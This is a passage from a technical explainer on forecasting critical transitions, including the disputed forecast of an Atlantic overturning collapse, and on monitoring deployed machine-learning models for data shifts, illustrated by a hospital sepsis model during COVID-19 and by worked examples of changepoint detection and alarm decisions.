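where specificity is the share of non-transitions that produce no warning. It is 1 for a perfect method, 0 for guessing and −1 for a method that is always wrong. The signal in the example above has an informedness of 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. In the monthly lake data, the two versions of EWSNet score 0.12 and −0.11, and autocorrelation across species scores 0.11. Informedness does not depend on how common transitions are, which makes it useful for comparing methods. For the same reason, it cannot show how far to believe a warning: the example signal scores 0.70 whether 14% or 67% of its warnings are correct. It also gives missed transitions and false alarms the same weight, although one may be far more costly.

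A method that forecasts probabilities is *calibrated* if transitions follow about 14% of its 14% forecasts, 50% of its 50% forecasts, and so on. In the example, a forecaster who always says 2% is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a system at risk. The Brier score penalises this lack of discrimination as well as poor calibration. It is 0.0196 for the constant forecast and 0.0177 for forecasts of 14% after a warning and 0.5% otherwise. The improvement is only about 10%, despite the signal's high informedness, because most transitions are still hard to predict individually.

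An analyst checking calibration would need about 880 systems like those in the example to collect 100 warnings, and the measured share of correct warnings would still have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Nobody can make this check for a system that has not tipped since modern measurements began.

### The disputed forecast of an Atlantic collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns colder water south at depth. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen predicted that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095.

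Continuous direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used a longer record of sea surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic instead. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold bifurcation, fitted an equation for this type of bifurcation to the record, and extrapolated to the tipping point. To obtain the confidence interval, they simulated new records from the fitted equation and repeated the estimate on each. The interval therefore reflects random variation under the fitted equation, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

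Critics object to both the data and the assumptions. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) argued in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that such methods cannot reliably predict when a system will tip. Lohmann points out that a good measure of the circulation's strength need not be a good indicator of critical slowing down. In several climate models, even the volume of water the circulation carries shows no warning before a collapse. In observations, variability has increased in some parts of the ocean and decreased in others nearby.

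The assumption of a fold determines how to extrapolate the trend. Lohmann notes that the circulation could instead lose stability through a Hopf bifurcation, where the return rate falls in a different pattern beforehand. In the pasture example, confusing the two led to a predicted tipping point more than 900 weeks too late. The collapse may also happen in stages. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), Lohmann modelled two regions that can tip separately. Different measurements gave different trends, which made it hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse was coming, or when.

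Greenhouse gases are also changing conditions faster than the deep ocean responds. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, ran a simplified model of the Atlantic circulation 20,000 times with the same rapid increase in fresh water. Only 21% of the runs tipped, and random fluctuations determined which ones. In a slower scenario, with 50,000 runs that tipped and 50,000 that did not, variance and autocorrelation had no predictive skill 200 years before tipping. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) reports that, in simulations of rate-induced tipping, the standard indicators tended to give false warnings for runs that recovered.

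Researchers who think forecasting is possible have responded with other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network that had some skill at forecasting 200 years ahead, but they tested it on the same simplified model that produced its training data. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) used salinity as well as temperature to predict a tipping point. It acknowledges that random disturbances could make the collapse happen earlier.

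Another response is to monitor the mechanism of collapse directly, for example by tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. In a long simulation with a detailed climate model, this indicator reached its minimum about 25 years before the collapse, whereas the variance and autocorrelation of the circulation's strength fell. *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions* (2026) reproduced the fall in variance and autocorrelation, but cautions that the indicator's minimum is much easier to recognise afterwards. Someone watching in real time could mistake an earlier dip for the turning point.

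Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (November 2026) reviewed the evidence in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* and concluded that observations can neither confirm nor rule out a long-term weakening of the AMOC. The direct record shows a slight decline that is only marginally significant. Other signs of change include a weaker deep current at 26°N and temporary shutdowns of deep mixing in the Labrador Sea between 2021 and 2023, but their connection to a possible collapse is unclear. They doubt that critical slowing down will give a usable warning even with longer records, because random fluctuations may trigger the collapse and the climate is changing so fast. The latest generation of climate models shows no slowing down in simulations of the historical period.

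The circulation may still be at risk even if their doubts about the warning signals are justified. When modelling groups extended their simulations to 2300, the deep part of the circulation shut down in every model with the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks question whether these models are too unstable, and recommend checking the processes behind the simulated collapses against observations. They estimate that detecting a long-term trend in the circulation itself will probably take 30 to 70 years of continuous measurements. The record began in 2004, so it will reach that length between 2034 and 2074, which may be after the date predicted in 2023.

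## Anticipating regime shifts in the data behind a deployed model

The Atlantic circulation could recover more slowly from disturbances before it collapses, but many deployed models get their data from processes that could not show this warning sign. An operator who wants an early warning should therefore first ask what might cause the data to change, and whether that cause would build up inside the process or arrive from outside.

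### Changes from inside and outside

Suppose a model predicts a hospital's weekly admissions for an infectious disease. As immunity wanes, small outbreaks take longer to die out, so admissions could show critical slowing down before a large epidemic. This is possible because infections cause further infections, and the strength of this feedback changes gradually.

A new billing code gives no warning in earlier data. If the hospital introduces it on January 1, the December records will look normal, because nothing in the process that generated them was weakening. The same is true when an engineer replaces a sensor or a government changes a rule. In a pandemic, the first arrival of a virus from abroad is also an outside shock to local data, but a resurgence of a virus already circulating may follow a gradual loss of immunity.

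Human behaviour may sometimes have the necessary feedback. For example, a student who falls behind may find the next exercise harder, so a loss of resilience is plausible. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) analysed 1.67 million practice attempts by 9,401 students on a mathematics website, and found signs of slowing down in 88.2% of students before they disengaged. This figure is a sensitivity, so it doesn't show what share of warnings would be correct.

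The paper also describes the indicators as universal, whatever mechanism generates the data. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) provides a counterexample. It calculated the indicators for five variables in a cloud-cover system with a tipping point. Autocorrelation rose in none of the five, and variance rose in only one.

### Which series to monitor

An operator can look for slowing down in the inputs, the outcomes, the prediction errors or the model's calibration. A good model removes much of this signal from its prediction errors.

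Suppose the difference y between weekly admissions and their normal level follows the earlier equation for critical slowing down, y_{n+1} = φ y_n + e_{n+1}, where the shocks e have variance 1. A model that estimated φ = 0.5 from old data predicts that y_{n+1} will be 0.5 y_n, so its error is (φ − 0.5) y_n + e_{n+1}. The table shows what happens if φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the system approaches a transition.

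| Series | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1.33 to 5.26 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Errors, model never retrained | 1.00 to 1.84 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Errors, model continually retrained | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0 to 0 |

Without retraining, the errors become more variable and more persistent, but by then the mean squared error has already risen by 84%, so the signal is partly detecting harm that has already happened. With continual retraining, the model estimates the new value of φ and only the shocks remain in the errors, so the errors don't show that the process is just as close to its transition. In this case, outcomes are better to monitor than errors if they arrive quickly enough. Otherwise, the operator has to rely on inputs that belong to the same weakening process, such as the number of people with symptoms.

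Calibration is even harder to use. If the predicted probabilities average 10% and 100 labels arrive each week, the observed weekly rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true gap between predicted and observed rates initially varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same rise in φ would raise the measured autocorrelation only from 0.05 to 0.27. An autocorrelation estimated from a year of weekly values has a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

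### Other reasons for rising variance and autocorrelation

The variance and autocorrelation of a model's errors can both rise when no transition is coming, and a common reason is a missing variable. Suppose an electricity model omits humidity, which has an autocorrelation of 0.9, and the other errors are independent with a variance of 1. If humidity's contribution to the error variance grows from 0.1 to 1, the total variance rises from 1.1 to 2 and the autocorrelation of the errors rises from 0.08 to 0.45. The persistent errors of Google Flu Trends were also a sign that the model was leaving out useful information.

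The target may also become harder to predict. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) points out that forecasts can fail because the target's variance has increased, even though its relation to the predictors has not changed. Seasons can have this effect every year. If errors are larger in winter, a rolling window that moves from summer into winter will show a rising variance.

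Changes in sampling are easy to overlook. A series with a weekly autocorrelation of 0.50 has a daily autocorrelation of about 0.91, so a switch from weekly to daily measurements would look like a large slowdown. If the number of labels per week falls from 400 to 100, the sampling variance of the weekly error rate quadruples.

A shift that has already happened can also look like a warning of one to come. Suppose the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and their average jumps by 2. If a share q of the rolling window lies after the jump, the variance within the window is 1 + 4q(1 − q). As q grows from 0 to 0.5, the variance rises smoothly from 1 to 2 and the autocorrelation rises from 0 to about 0.5. An analyst should therefore test for a jump in the average before treating either trend as a warning.

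Overlap between forecasts is enough to make their errors autocorrelated. If a model forecasts the total for the next 30 days and issues a new forecast daily, successive forecasts share 29 days. Even if the daily errors are independent, the errors in the totals have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 29/30, or 0.97. For seven-day totals it is 0.86, so lengthening the horizon could produce a false signal. Using only forecasts that don't overlap solves this problem but leaves about 12 values a year.

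When an operator retrains a model periodically, its errors may fall after each retraining and then grow until the next. A window that covers several model versions therefore mixes the behaviour of the process with the effects of the retraining schedule. The errors of a reference model that the operator never retrains and uses only for monitoring give a better series.

### Tests on real prediction errors

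A limited literature search found no direct test of whether critical slowing down appears in a deployed model's errors before the model fails. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry sources, divides techniques for concept drift into those that track error rates and those that compare distributions. Both kinds detect a change after it has begun, so standard practice does not provide early warning.

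In the closest test, *Critical Transitions in Intensive Care Units*, Ghalati, Samal and colleagues (2019) repeatedly fitted a model to a moving window of each patient's measurements and forecast the next ones. They calculated the *surprise loss*, the error on new data minus the average error on the fitting data, and took the peak of its smoothed values as the critical transition. In patients who developed septic shock, this peak came a median of more than 35 hours before onset.

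They then compared 630 patients with septic shock and 6,236 without sepsis, using measurements taken around the peak. For 14 of 19 clinical variables, the peak in surprise loss separated the groups more reliably than the peaks in variance or autocorrelation. This is some evidence that forecast errors can reveal a change that the standard indicators miss. But every record has a highest value, even when the patient never became septic, and nobody can identify it until the record is complete, so a doctor could not have had the 35 hours as warning time.

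In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how errors change as models age by training four kinds of model on 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, weather records and financial markets, and simulating deployments at random dates. Accuracy fell with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though they had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target. One neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model remained accurate on the same data. A sudden rise in error may therefore depend as much on the model as on the process that generates the data.

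In some of their examples, the spread of errors widened as the models aged. This resembles the rising variance that precedes a tipping point, which comes from a single process recovering more slowly from disturbances. But here the spread was across many simulated deployments, and it widened because some old models did much worse than others.

*TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) adapts a model of fusion plasma to electricity grids and uses signs of slowing down to judge when to trust the model's predictions. These indicators could be useful for that purpose even if they cannot forecast when the model will fail.

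### Regime-switching models

Another approach is to model the changes themselves. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, describes a series whose average level depends on an unobserved regime s_t:

y_t = c_{s_t} + φ y_{t−1} + ε_t.

In the simplest version there are two regimes, and the chance of switching depends only on the current one. After each observation, the method updates the probability of each regime in two steps:

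1. Start from last week's probabilities and allow for the chance of a switch.
2. Multiply each probability by how likely the new observation is under that regime, then rescale them to add up to 1.

Suppose it was certain last week that the old regime still held, the weekly chance of switching is 1%, and switches are permanent. If each week's observation is ten times as likely under the new regime as under the old, the probability that the switch has happened is 9% after one week, 53% after two and 92% after three. The method detects the new regime quickly, using data from after the switch.

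Forecasting the switch is a separate problem. If the old regime is still in place, the chance of a switch within 12 weeks is

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%.

If there has still been no switch a month later, the chance of one in the following 12 weeks is again 11.4%. The model assumes that the latest observations, whether calm or turbulent, have no bearing on the next switch.

Even this constant figure is uncertain. An operator who has seen three switches in 300 weeks would estimate a weekly chance of 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Over 12 weeks, that interval implies a chance of a switch between about 2% and 30%.

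The forecast can improve if some measured variable z predicts the switch. A common formula makes the weekly chance

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c₀ + c₁z))).

With c₀ = −4.6 and c₁ = 2, the weekly chance of a switch is 1% when z = 0 and 7% when z = 1. If z stays at 1, the chance of a switch within 12 weeks is 58%. Hamilton warns that such effects are hard to estimate because most records contain few switches, so most applications keep the probabilities constant.

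The variable must also come before the switch. *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* (Filardo, 1998) shows that the usual estimation method is valid if, given the outcomes, the variable is uncorrelated with the current regime. Help desk complaints would fail this condition if they rise because a new file format has already broken the data. Using last week's complaints may not help if the outcomes respond late.

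Filardo (1994) reported that economic indicators help predict turning points in output. However, Estima, a statistical software publisher, warns that the paper's results contain clear errors and that nobody can reproduce them from the data Filardo provided.

Economists have also tried to predict forecast failures directly. In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) regressed surprise losses on variables that were available when the forecast was made. For a model that predicts US inflation from unemployment, the volatility of inflation and measures of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates helped explain the losses at horizons of one month and one year. Such a regression is closer to what an operator needs than a trend in the errors alone. But it was fitted and assessed on the same historical period, so it doesn't show how well the method would have predicted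 later breakdowns.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Regime-switching models work best when regimes recur, as recessions do, but a deployed model may face conditions nobody has seen before. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) proposes a method that needs no list of regimes. The method tracks the *run length*, the time since the last change, by assigning a probability to every possible value.

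The chance of a change at each step is called the *hazard*, H. Let w_r be the current probability of run length r, and π_r the probability of the new observation given the last r observations. After each observation, the method calculates

weight of run length r + 1 = w_r · π_r · (1 − H),

weight of run length 0 = Σ_r w_r · π_r · H,

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the last 50 errors were small and today's is large, π_50 is low. Short runs predict less confidently, so they lose less weight. After several large errors, most of the probability moves to run lengths of a few days.

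With a constant hazard, the second weight is always a share H of the total. If H is 1%, the probability that a change has happened at the current step is therefore 1% every week, however unusual the latest observation is. The method can detect the change only afterwards, when later observations fit a short run better than a long one. Adams and MacKay applied it to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, a period that included the oil embargo of October 1973. With their constant hazard of 1 in 250, the estimated chance of a change was the same the day before the embargo as on any other day.

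*Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to estimate the time until the next change. The paper shows that with a constant hazard, this estimate doesn't depend on the data. The estimate becomes informative when the runs between changes have a typical length, as phases of sleep do. Suppose a supplier updates its software every 20 to 30 weeks, with each of the 11 possible intervals equally likely. The chance of an update within the next 12 weeks is zero just after an update, 27% ten weeks after it and 100% 18 weeks after it. *BLAST* (2025) recommends using this kind of prior knowledge to set the hazard, and using a constant hazard when there is no such knowledge.

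A forecasting model can appear to anticipate a shift when it is only reacting to new inputs. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts for series with and without a shift in an underlying relation. At the moment of the shift, every pair of forecasts was identical. The forecasts diverged later because the models received 192 observations from after the shift. According to the paper, this divergence does not mean that a model detected the shift.

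Recognising a regime does not show that the model's performance has suffered. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, stresses that a model's forecasting performance can change without a break in its parameters, and that such a break need not change its performance.

### Planned changes and early sites

The best warnings of external changes usually come from sources other than the model's data. A supplier's release notes may give the date of a new file format months ahead. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends raising the assumed probability of a shift around product launches, price changes and new policies, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

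Anticipating a switch also helps the operator recognize it sooner. In the regime-switching example, one observation that was ten times as likely under the new regime raised the probability of that regime from 1% to 9%. If the operator had assumed a 30% chance of a switch that week because of a planned migration, the same observation would have raised the probability to 81%.

When sites change at different times, results from the first can provide early warning for the others. Suppose S normally matches the label in 95% of cases, and hospital A moves to new software in March, with hospital B due to follow in June. Among 40 labelled cases collected at A after the move, there should be about two mismatches if S is unaffected and about 20 if the software has made S uninformative. B can then use a change detected at A as a forecast of its own. The forecast may be wrong if B configures the software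 differently or its patients differ from A's.

### Expert lists of events

People who know the business can list events that would change the data. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. If the shop ran a campaign aimed at young people, the average customer age in the model's inputs would fall, but the reasons customers leave would stay the same, so the model would not become wrong. A competitor's campaign could also change the inputs, by reducing page visits from young customers, but it could make the model wrong because those customers would also become more likely to leave.

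In one method, an expert describes possible events in advance, including each event's likely effect on the inputs and how certain the expert is of that effect. For example, the expert might expect the average age to become 18, give or take a year. When the inputs change, the system compares how well each description explains the new data. In simulations, the method identified events more accurately when the experts' estimates were precise and correct. A poor estimate did less damage when the expert had marked it as uncertain.

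A list of such events mainly helps to explain a change after it begins, although it also shows which events to watch for. Leest and colleagues leave open whether experts can describe real events in enough detail. Input data alone can't always identify the cause either. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies by Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), gives three possible explanations for a sudden drop in page visits by young users: a temporary campaign for older shoppers, a competitor's sale, or a fault in the data pipeline. An engineer would need the marketing calendar, news of competitors and the pipeline's error logs to tell them apart.

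### Shadow models

A *shadow model* is a simple model that an operator regularly refits to recent data and compares with the deployed one. Katz explains that if the shadow model is clearly more accurate, the relation between the features and the outcome has probably changed. If both do badly, the cause may be the features, the labels or the data pipeline.

In the two-feature example, both models follow S at first. Suppose the shadow model uses the last 12 weeks of labelled data and S becomes uninformative. Once a fraction q of that data comes from after the change, S matches the label in (95 − 45q)% of cases. This falls below C's 80% when q exceeds one third, so the shadow model switches to C after about four weeks. With a shorter window, the model would switch sooner, but its estimates would be noisier. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) warns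 that a model fitted only to data from after an estimated break can forecast worse than one that ignores the break.

A shadow model can give advance warning when part of the outcome becomes visible early. In Katz's example, a travel company used to receive 60% of its bookings at least 30 days before arrival, but customers now book later and the share has fallen to 40%. If the company has 400 bookings for a date 30 days away, the final total would be 667 under the old share and 1,000 under the new one. A shadow model of booking times can reveal the change before those guests arrive. However, fewer early bookings can also mean fewer people plan to travel, and it may take several weeks of later bookings to tell which is true.

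### Choosing which events to watch

An operator cannot monitor every supplier, regulator and competitor for changes that could affect the model. Knowing why a spurious feature predicts the label narrows the search, because the reason also suggests what would end the correlation. The table applies this to features from earlier examples.

| Feature | Why it predicts the label | Event to watch for | Where to look |
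|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a blood test | Doctors order it when a patient looks unwell | Testing of everyone on admission | Hospital's clinical protocols |
| Marker on an X-ray | It identifies a hospital with more pneumonia | New scanner or labelling practice | Radiology department's equipment plans |
| Searches for complications of flu | Flu and other respiratory illnesses peak together in winter | Outbreak outside winter | Public health bulletins |
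| Volume of flu-related searches | People search more when they are ill | New search suggestions | Search engine's release notes |

An operator who knows about a planned change can estimate the damage in advance. For example, if hospital managers plan to test every patient on admission, an analyst can set the test-order input to "ordered" for every patient in the old data and measure how much accuracy falls. The operator then knows when the model's accuracy will fall and roughly by how much, which a trend in variance could not show.

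The list can be no better than the operator's understanding of the features, and some events will come without notice. Even then, news of the event may arrive before the labels do. The first reports of swine flu, for example, could have warned anyone who knew which searches Google Flu Trends relied on.

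## Running the monitors and responding to alarms

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts from its sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

### The sepsis model

Many US hospitals use this sepsis model, which Epic Systems supplies with its medical record software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after COVID-19 reached each of four health systems.

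| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week later | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

The number of alerts hardly changed in the first week because the hospitals were emptying, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. A monitor that tracked the share would therefore have given an earlier warning than one that counted alerts.

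Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many healthier patients. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to 14% (953/6,634). The rest of the rise must have come from patients who were more likely to trigger an alert.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. One of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. But the alert counts cannot confirm this explanation. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that a sicker mix of patients could explain the higher share. The alerts may have been as accurate as before but too numerous for an overstretched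 hospital. To find out, doctors would have had to review a random sample of patient records from before and after the change.

The model also had weaknesses unrelated to the pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that it ranked patients' risk correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes research suggesting that the model relied on tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis.

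### A working arrangement

An operator can combine the methods from earlier sections into an arrangement with five parts, each of which catches a different failure:

1. A register records the events that would break the model's spurious features, like the table in the previous section. It catches planned or publicly reported changes, sometimes before they affect the data.
2. Input and data-quality checks run on every batch. They catch software faults and changes in the mix of cases.
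3. Staff label a steady random sample of cases, whatever the model predicted. This catches changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, even if the inputs look the same.
4. A sequential test raises an alarm when the labels show that risk has risen by more than the tolerance. It catches harmful shifts that nobody foresaw, including those too gradual for staff to notice.
5. A named person has the authority to pause or replace the model. This prevents an alarm from going unanswered.

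A hospital's register might also list who would hear of each event first and how to respond. The table adapts a checklist by Finlayson and colleagues that covers changes in technology, patient population and behaviour.

| The model relies on | Event that would break the relation | Who would hear first | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever as a sign of bacterial sepsis | New infectious disease | Ward staff | Review the records behind a sample of alerts |
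| Orders for tests | New standard set of orders | Department that writes it | Replay the change on old data |
| Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage | More sensitive laboratory test | Laboratory | Compare predictions from both tests |
| Diagnosis codes | New coding system | Records department | Translate the codes, or retrain if that is impossible |

Input checks are worthwhile because data faults are common. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking, financial technology and online retail. Data faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven groups. One team took months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. Another team reduced false alarms by responding only when several signals, such as the number of missing values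 and the distribution of predictions, changed together. That rule would miss a change in the outcome that did not affect those signals, so the team would still need labels.

The size of the label sample determines how quickly the sequential test can respond. With 20 labels a day, the restarted test in the earlier example took about 13 days to detect a rise in error from 10% to 25%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing performance only after another test has found a change in the data. If labels are already arriving, testing performance continuously is safer, because the test for data changes may miss a harmful one.

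The need for a named person came up at workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants asked who could act on a finding and were unclear about the plan after monitoring detected an anomaly. Michigan's committee could switch the model off, so the nurses' complaints led to a decision. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for staff to report concerns and telling them what happened as a result.

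### Changed inputs or a changed relation

When labels show that performance has fallen, the operator needs to know why, because different causes require different remedies. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from a standard formula that splits the change in risk into two parts:

R_new − R_old = { E_new[r_old(X)] − E_old[r_old(X)] } + E_new[r_new(X) − r_old(X)].

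Here r_old(x) and r_new(x) are the model's average loss on cases with input x, before and after the change. The first part is the effect of the new mix of inputs if the average loss for each input had stayed the same. The second part is the effect of changes in the average loss for each input, which implies that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

Suppose a hospital model's overall error rate rises from 7% to 15%:

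| Age | Share of old cases | Share of new cases | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 50% | 15% | 25% |

With the new mix of ages and the old error rates, the overall error rate would be 0.5 · 5% + 0.5 · 15% = 10%. The changed mix therefore accounts for 3 of the 8 points, and the changed relation for the other 5.

This split depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst changes the error rates first and the mix second, the relation accounts for 2 points and the mix for 6. The results differ because the higher error rate among older patients raises the overall error rate more when there are more of them. An analyst should calculate the split both ways before choosing a remedy.

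The formula also requires old cases that resemble the new ones. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare error rates only on inputs that are common in both periods, which gives three possible sources of loss:

- Difficult but familiar cases have become more common. The operator can refit the model with more weight on them.
- The relation has changed. The operator may need new labels or additional features.
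- The model does badly on unfamiliar cases. The operator can collect labelled examples of them.

Average performance can hide a much larger fall in one group. Singh and colleagues tested a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital. It was trained at an academic hospital, then moved to one with a different patient population. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. Their method identified the number of emergency department visits as a likely source of both kinds of loss. The two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy, the changed mix of inputs no longer caused a significant fall in any group.

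### Causal attribution

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, can help locate the source of a change more precisely. Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, the process by which its causes determine it. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in performance among the mechanisms that changed. In the example with two age groups, this means averaging the results from the two orders of calculation, which assigns 4.5 points to the mix of ages and 3.5 to the relation.

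*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes also including the software in the graph, so that an alarm reaches the right team. Suppose an online shop's records show a change in customer activity. If the customers are younger than before, and people of each age behave as they did, the change in age explains the change in activity. If the customers' ages have not changed, a failed data job is one possible cause. The researchers have not yet evaluated this proposal.

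These methods need a reasonably accurate graph. In simulations in *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a method for finding root causes succeeded in 88% and 84% of trials in two runs with the correct graph. It succeeded in 84% after the researchers added half as many false connections as there were true ones, and in 76% after they deleted half the true ones. The size of the system mattered more, with success falling from 98% with five variables to 54% with ten. Methods that just picked the variables that had shifted most succeeded in only 14% of trials with ten variables, but the researchers had designed the simulation to make this approach give wrong answers.

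Learning the causal graph from data is unreliable. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), a graph learned from real data differed substantially from the reference graph even when the data contained no anomalies. A wrong graph can also make the method flag too many variables. For example, if a fault in the age field changes a patient's risk score, the method can identify age alone as the source when the graph has an arrow from age to score, but would flag both without that arrow. Engineers should therefore use causal attribution to decide what to check first, and confirm the cause before making a repair.

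### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A model can appear to get worse because people use it successfully. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those 40 cases, 20 patients deteriorate. The share of correct warnings appears to fall from 40% to 20%, although the model still predicts who would deteriorate without extra treatment as well as before. A model retrained on these records would underestimate that risk for similar patients and might stop flagging them.

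According to Michigan Medicine, a sepsis model's developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. If a hospital monitored the model with that definition, it would count an alert as correct whenever the alert prompted a doctor to order antibiotics.

A refused loan leaves no repayment record. As with other selective labels, the lender can collect the missing data by approving a random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

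A *randomized holdout* applies the same idea more generally. The operator records the model's predictions for a small random share of cases but does not act on them, and can then see what happens without the model's influence. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, two teams used holdouts, but two others could not because of regulations or the risk to the business.

Holdouts are hardest to justify in medicine, where they may withhold a useful warning. A hospital could limit the holdout to patients just above the alert threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn nothing about those at highest risk. Doctors may still treat patients whose alerts are withheld, so the holdout measures outcomes under ordinary care rather than outcomes without treatment.

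Small holdouts are also slow. A hospital that has 100 alerts a week and withholds 5% of them gains five cases a week. Measuring a 40% rate of deterioration with a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 96 cases, which would take about 19 weeks. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently before its first use in a new setting. This provides a baseline without taking away warnings that doctors already rely on, but it cannot reveal a later change.

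### When an alarm justifies action

Let p be the probability that a harmful shift has occurred, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avert if the shift is real. Acting costs C in either case, while doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. The operator should therefore act when

pL > C, or p > C/L.

L includes only the losses that the action would prevent. C includes any harm from acting on a false alarm, such as missed cases of sepsis while a model is switched off. Switching off a weak model does less harm, because its warnings are less useful.

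Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about a website's filter for abusive comments. Having people review every comment for two weeks would cost $20,000 and, if the shift is real, avert $80,000 in losses. The full review is worthwhile only if p, the probability that the shift is real, exceeds 20,000/80,000 = 25%. It is not worthwhile if p is 14%, as it was after the warning in the earlier base-rate example.

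A cheaper check may still be worthwhile. Suppose labelling a random sample of comments would cost $2,000 and quickly show whether the shift is real. The table compares the expected costs.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14% · $80,000 | $11,200 |
| Start the full review | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Check first, then review if necessary | $2,000 + 14% · $20,000 | $4,800 |

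Checking first has the lowest expected loss. Its advantage would shrink if the check could give the wrong answer, or if the labels were slow to arrive, because losses would continue in the meantime. The operator can estimate these losses before an alarm occurs, so that the person in charge only has to estimate p.

### Choosing a response

If the cause is a recording fault, the best response is usually to repair the data, as in the emergency department example. Otherwise, the operator has four main options.

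| Response | Most useful when | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | A new release caused the fault | The earlier version may rely on the same spurious feature |
| Human review | The cause is unknown | People are slow and may defer to the model |
| Recalibration | The outcome has become more or less common | It does not improve the model's ranking of cases |
| Retraining | The change will last and there are enough new labels | The model may learn a fragile relation again |

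Rolling back would probably not have helped with the sepsis model if the pandemic had changed what fever indicated, because any version fitted to earlier patients would have the same problem. Human review is more flexible but quickly takes a lot of staff time. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals averaged 57 sepsis alerts each per day. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take an average hospital more than nine hours a day.

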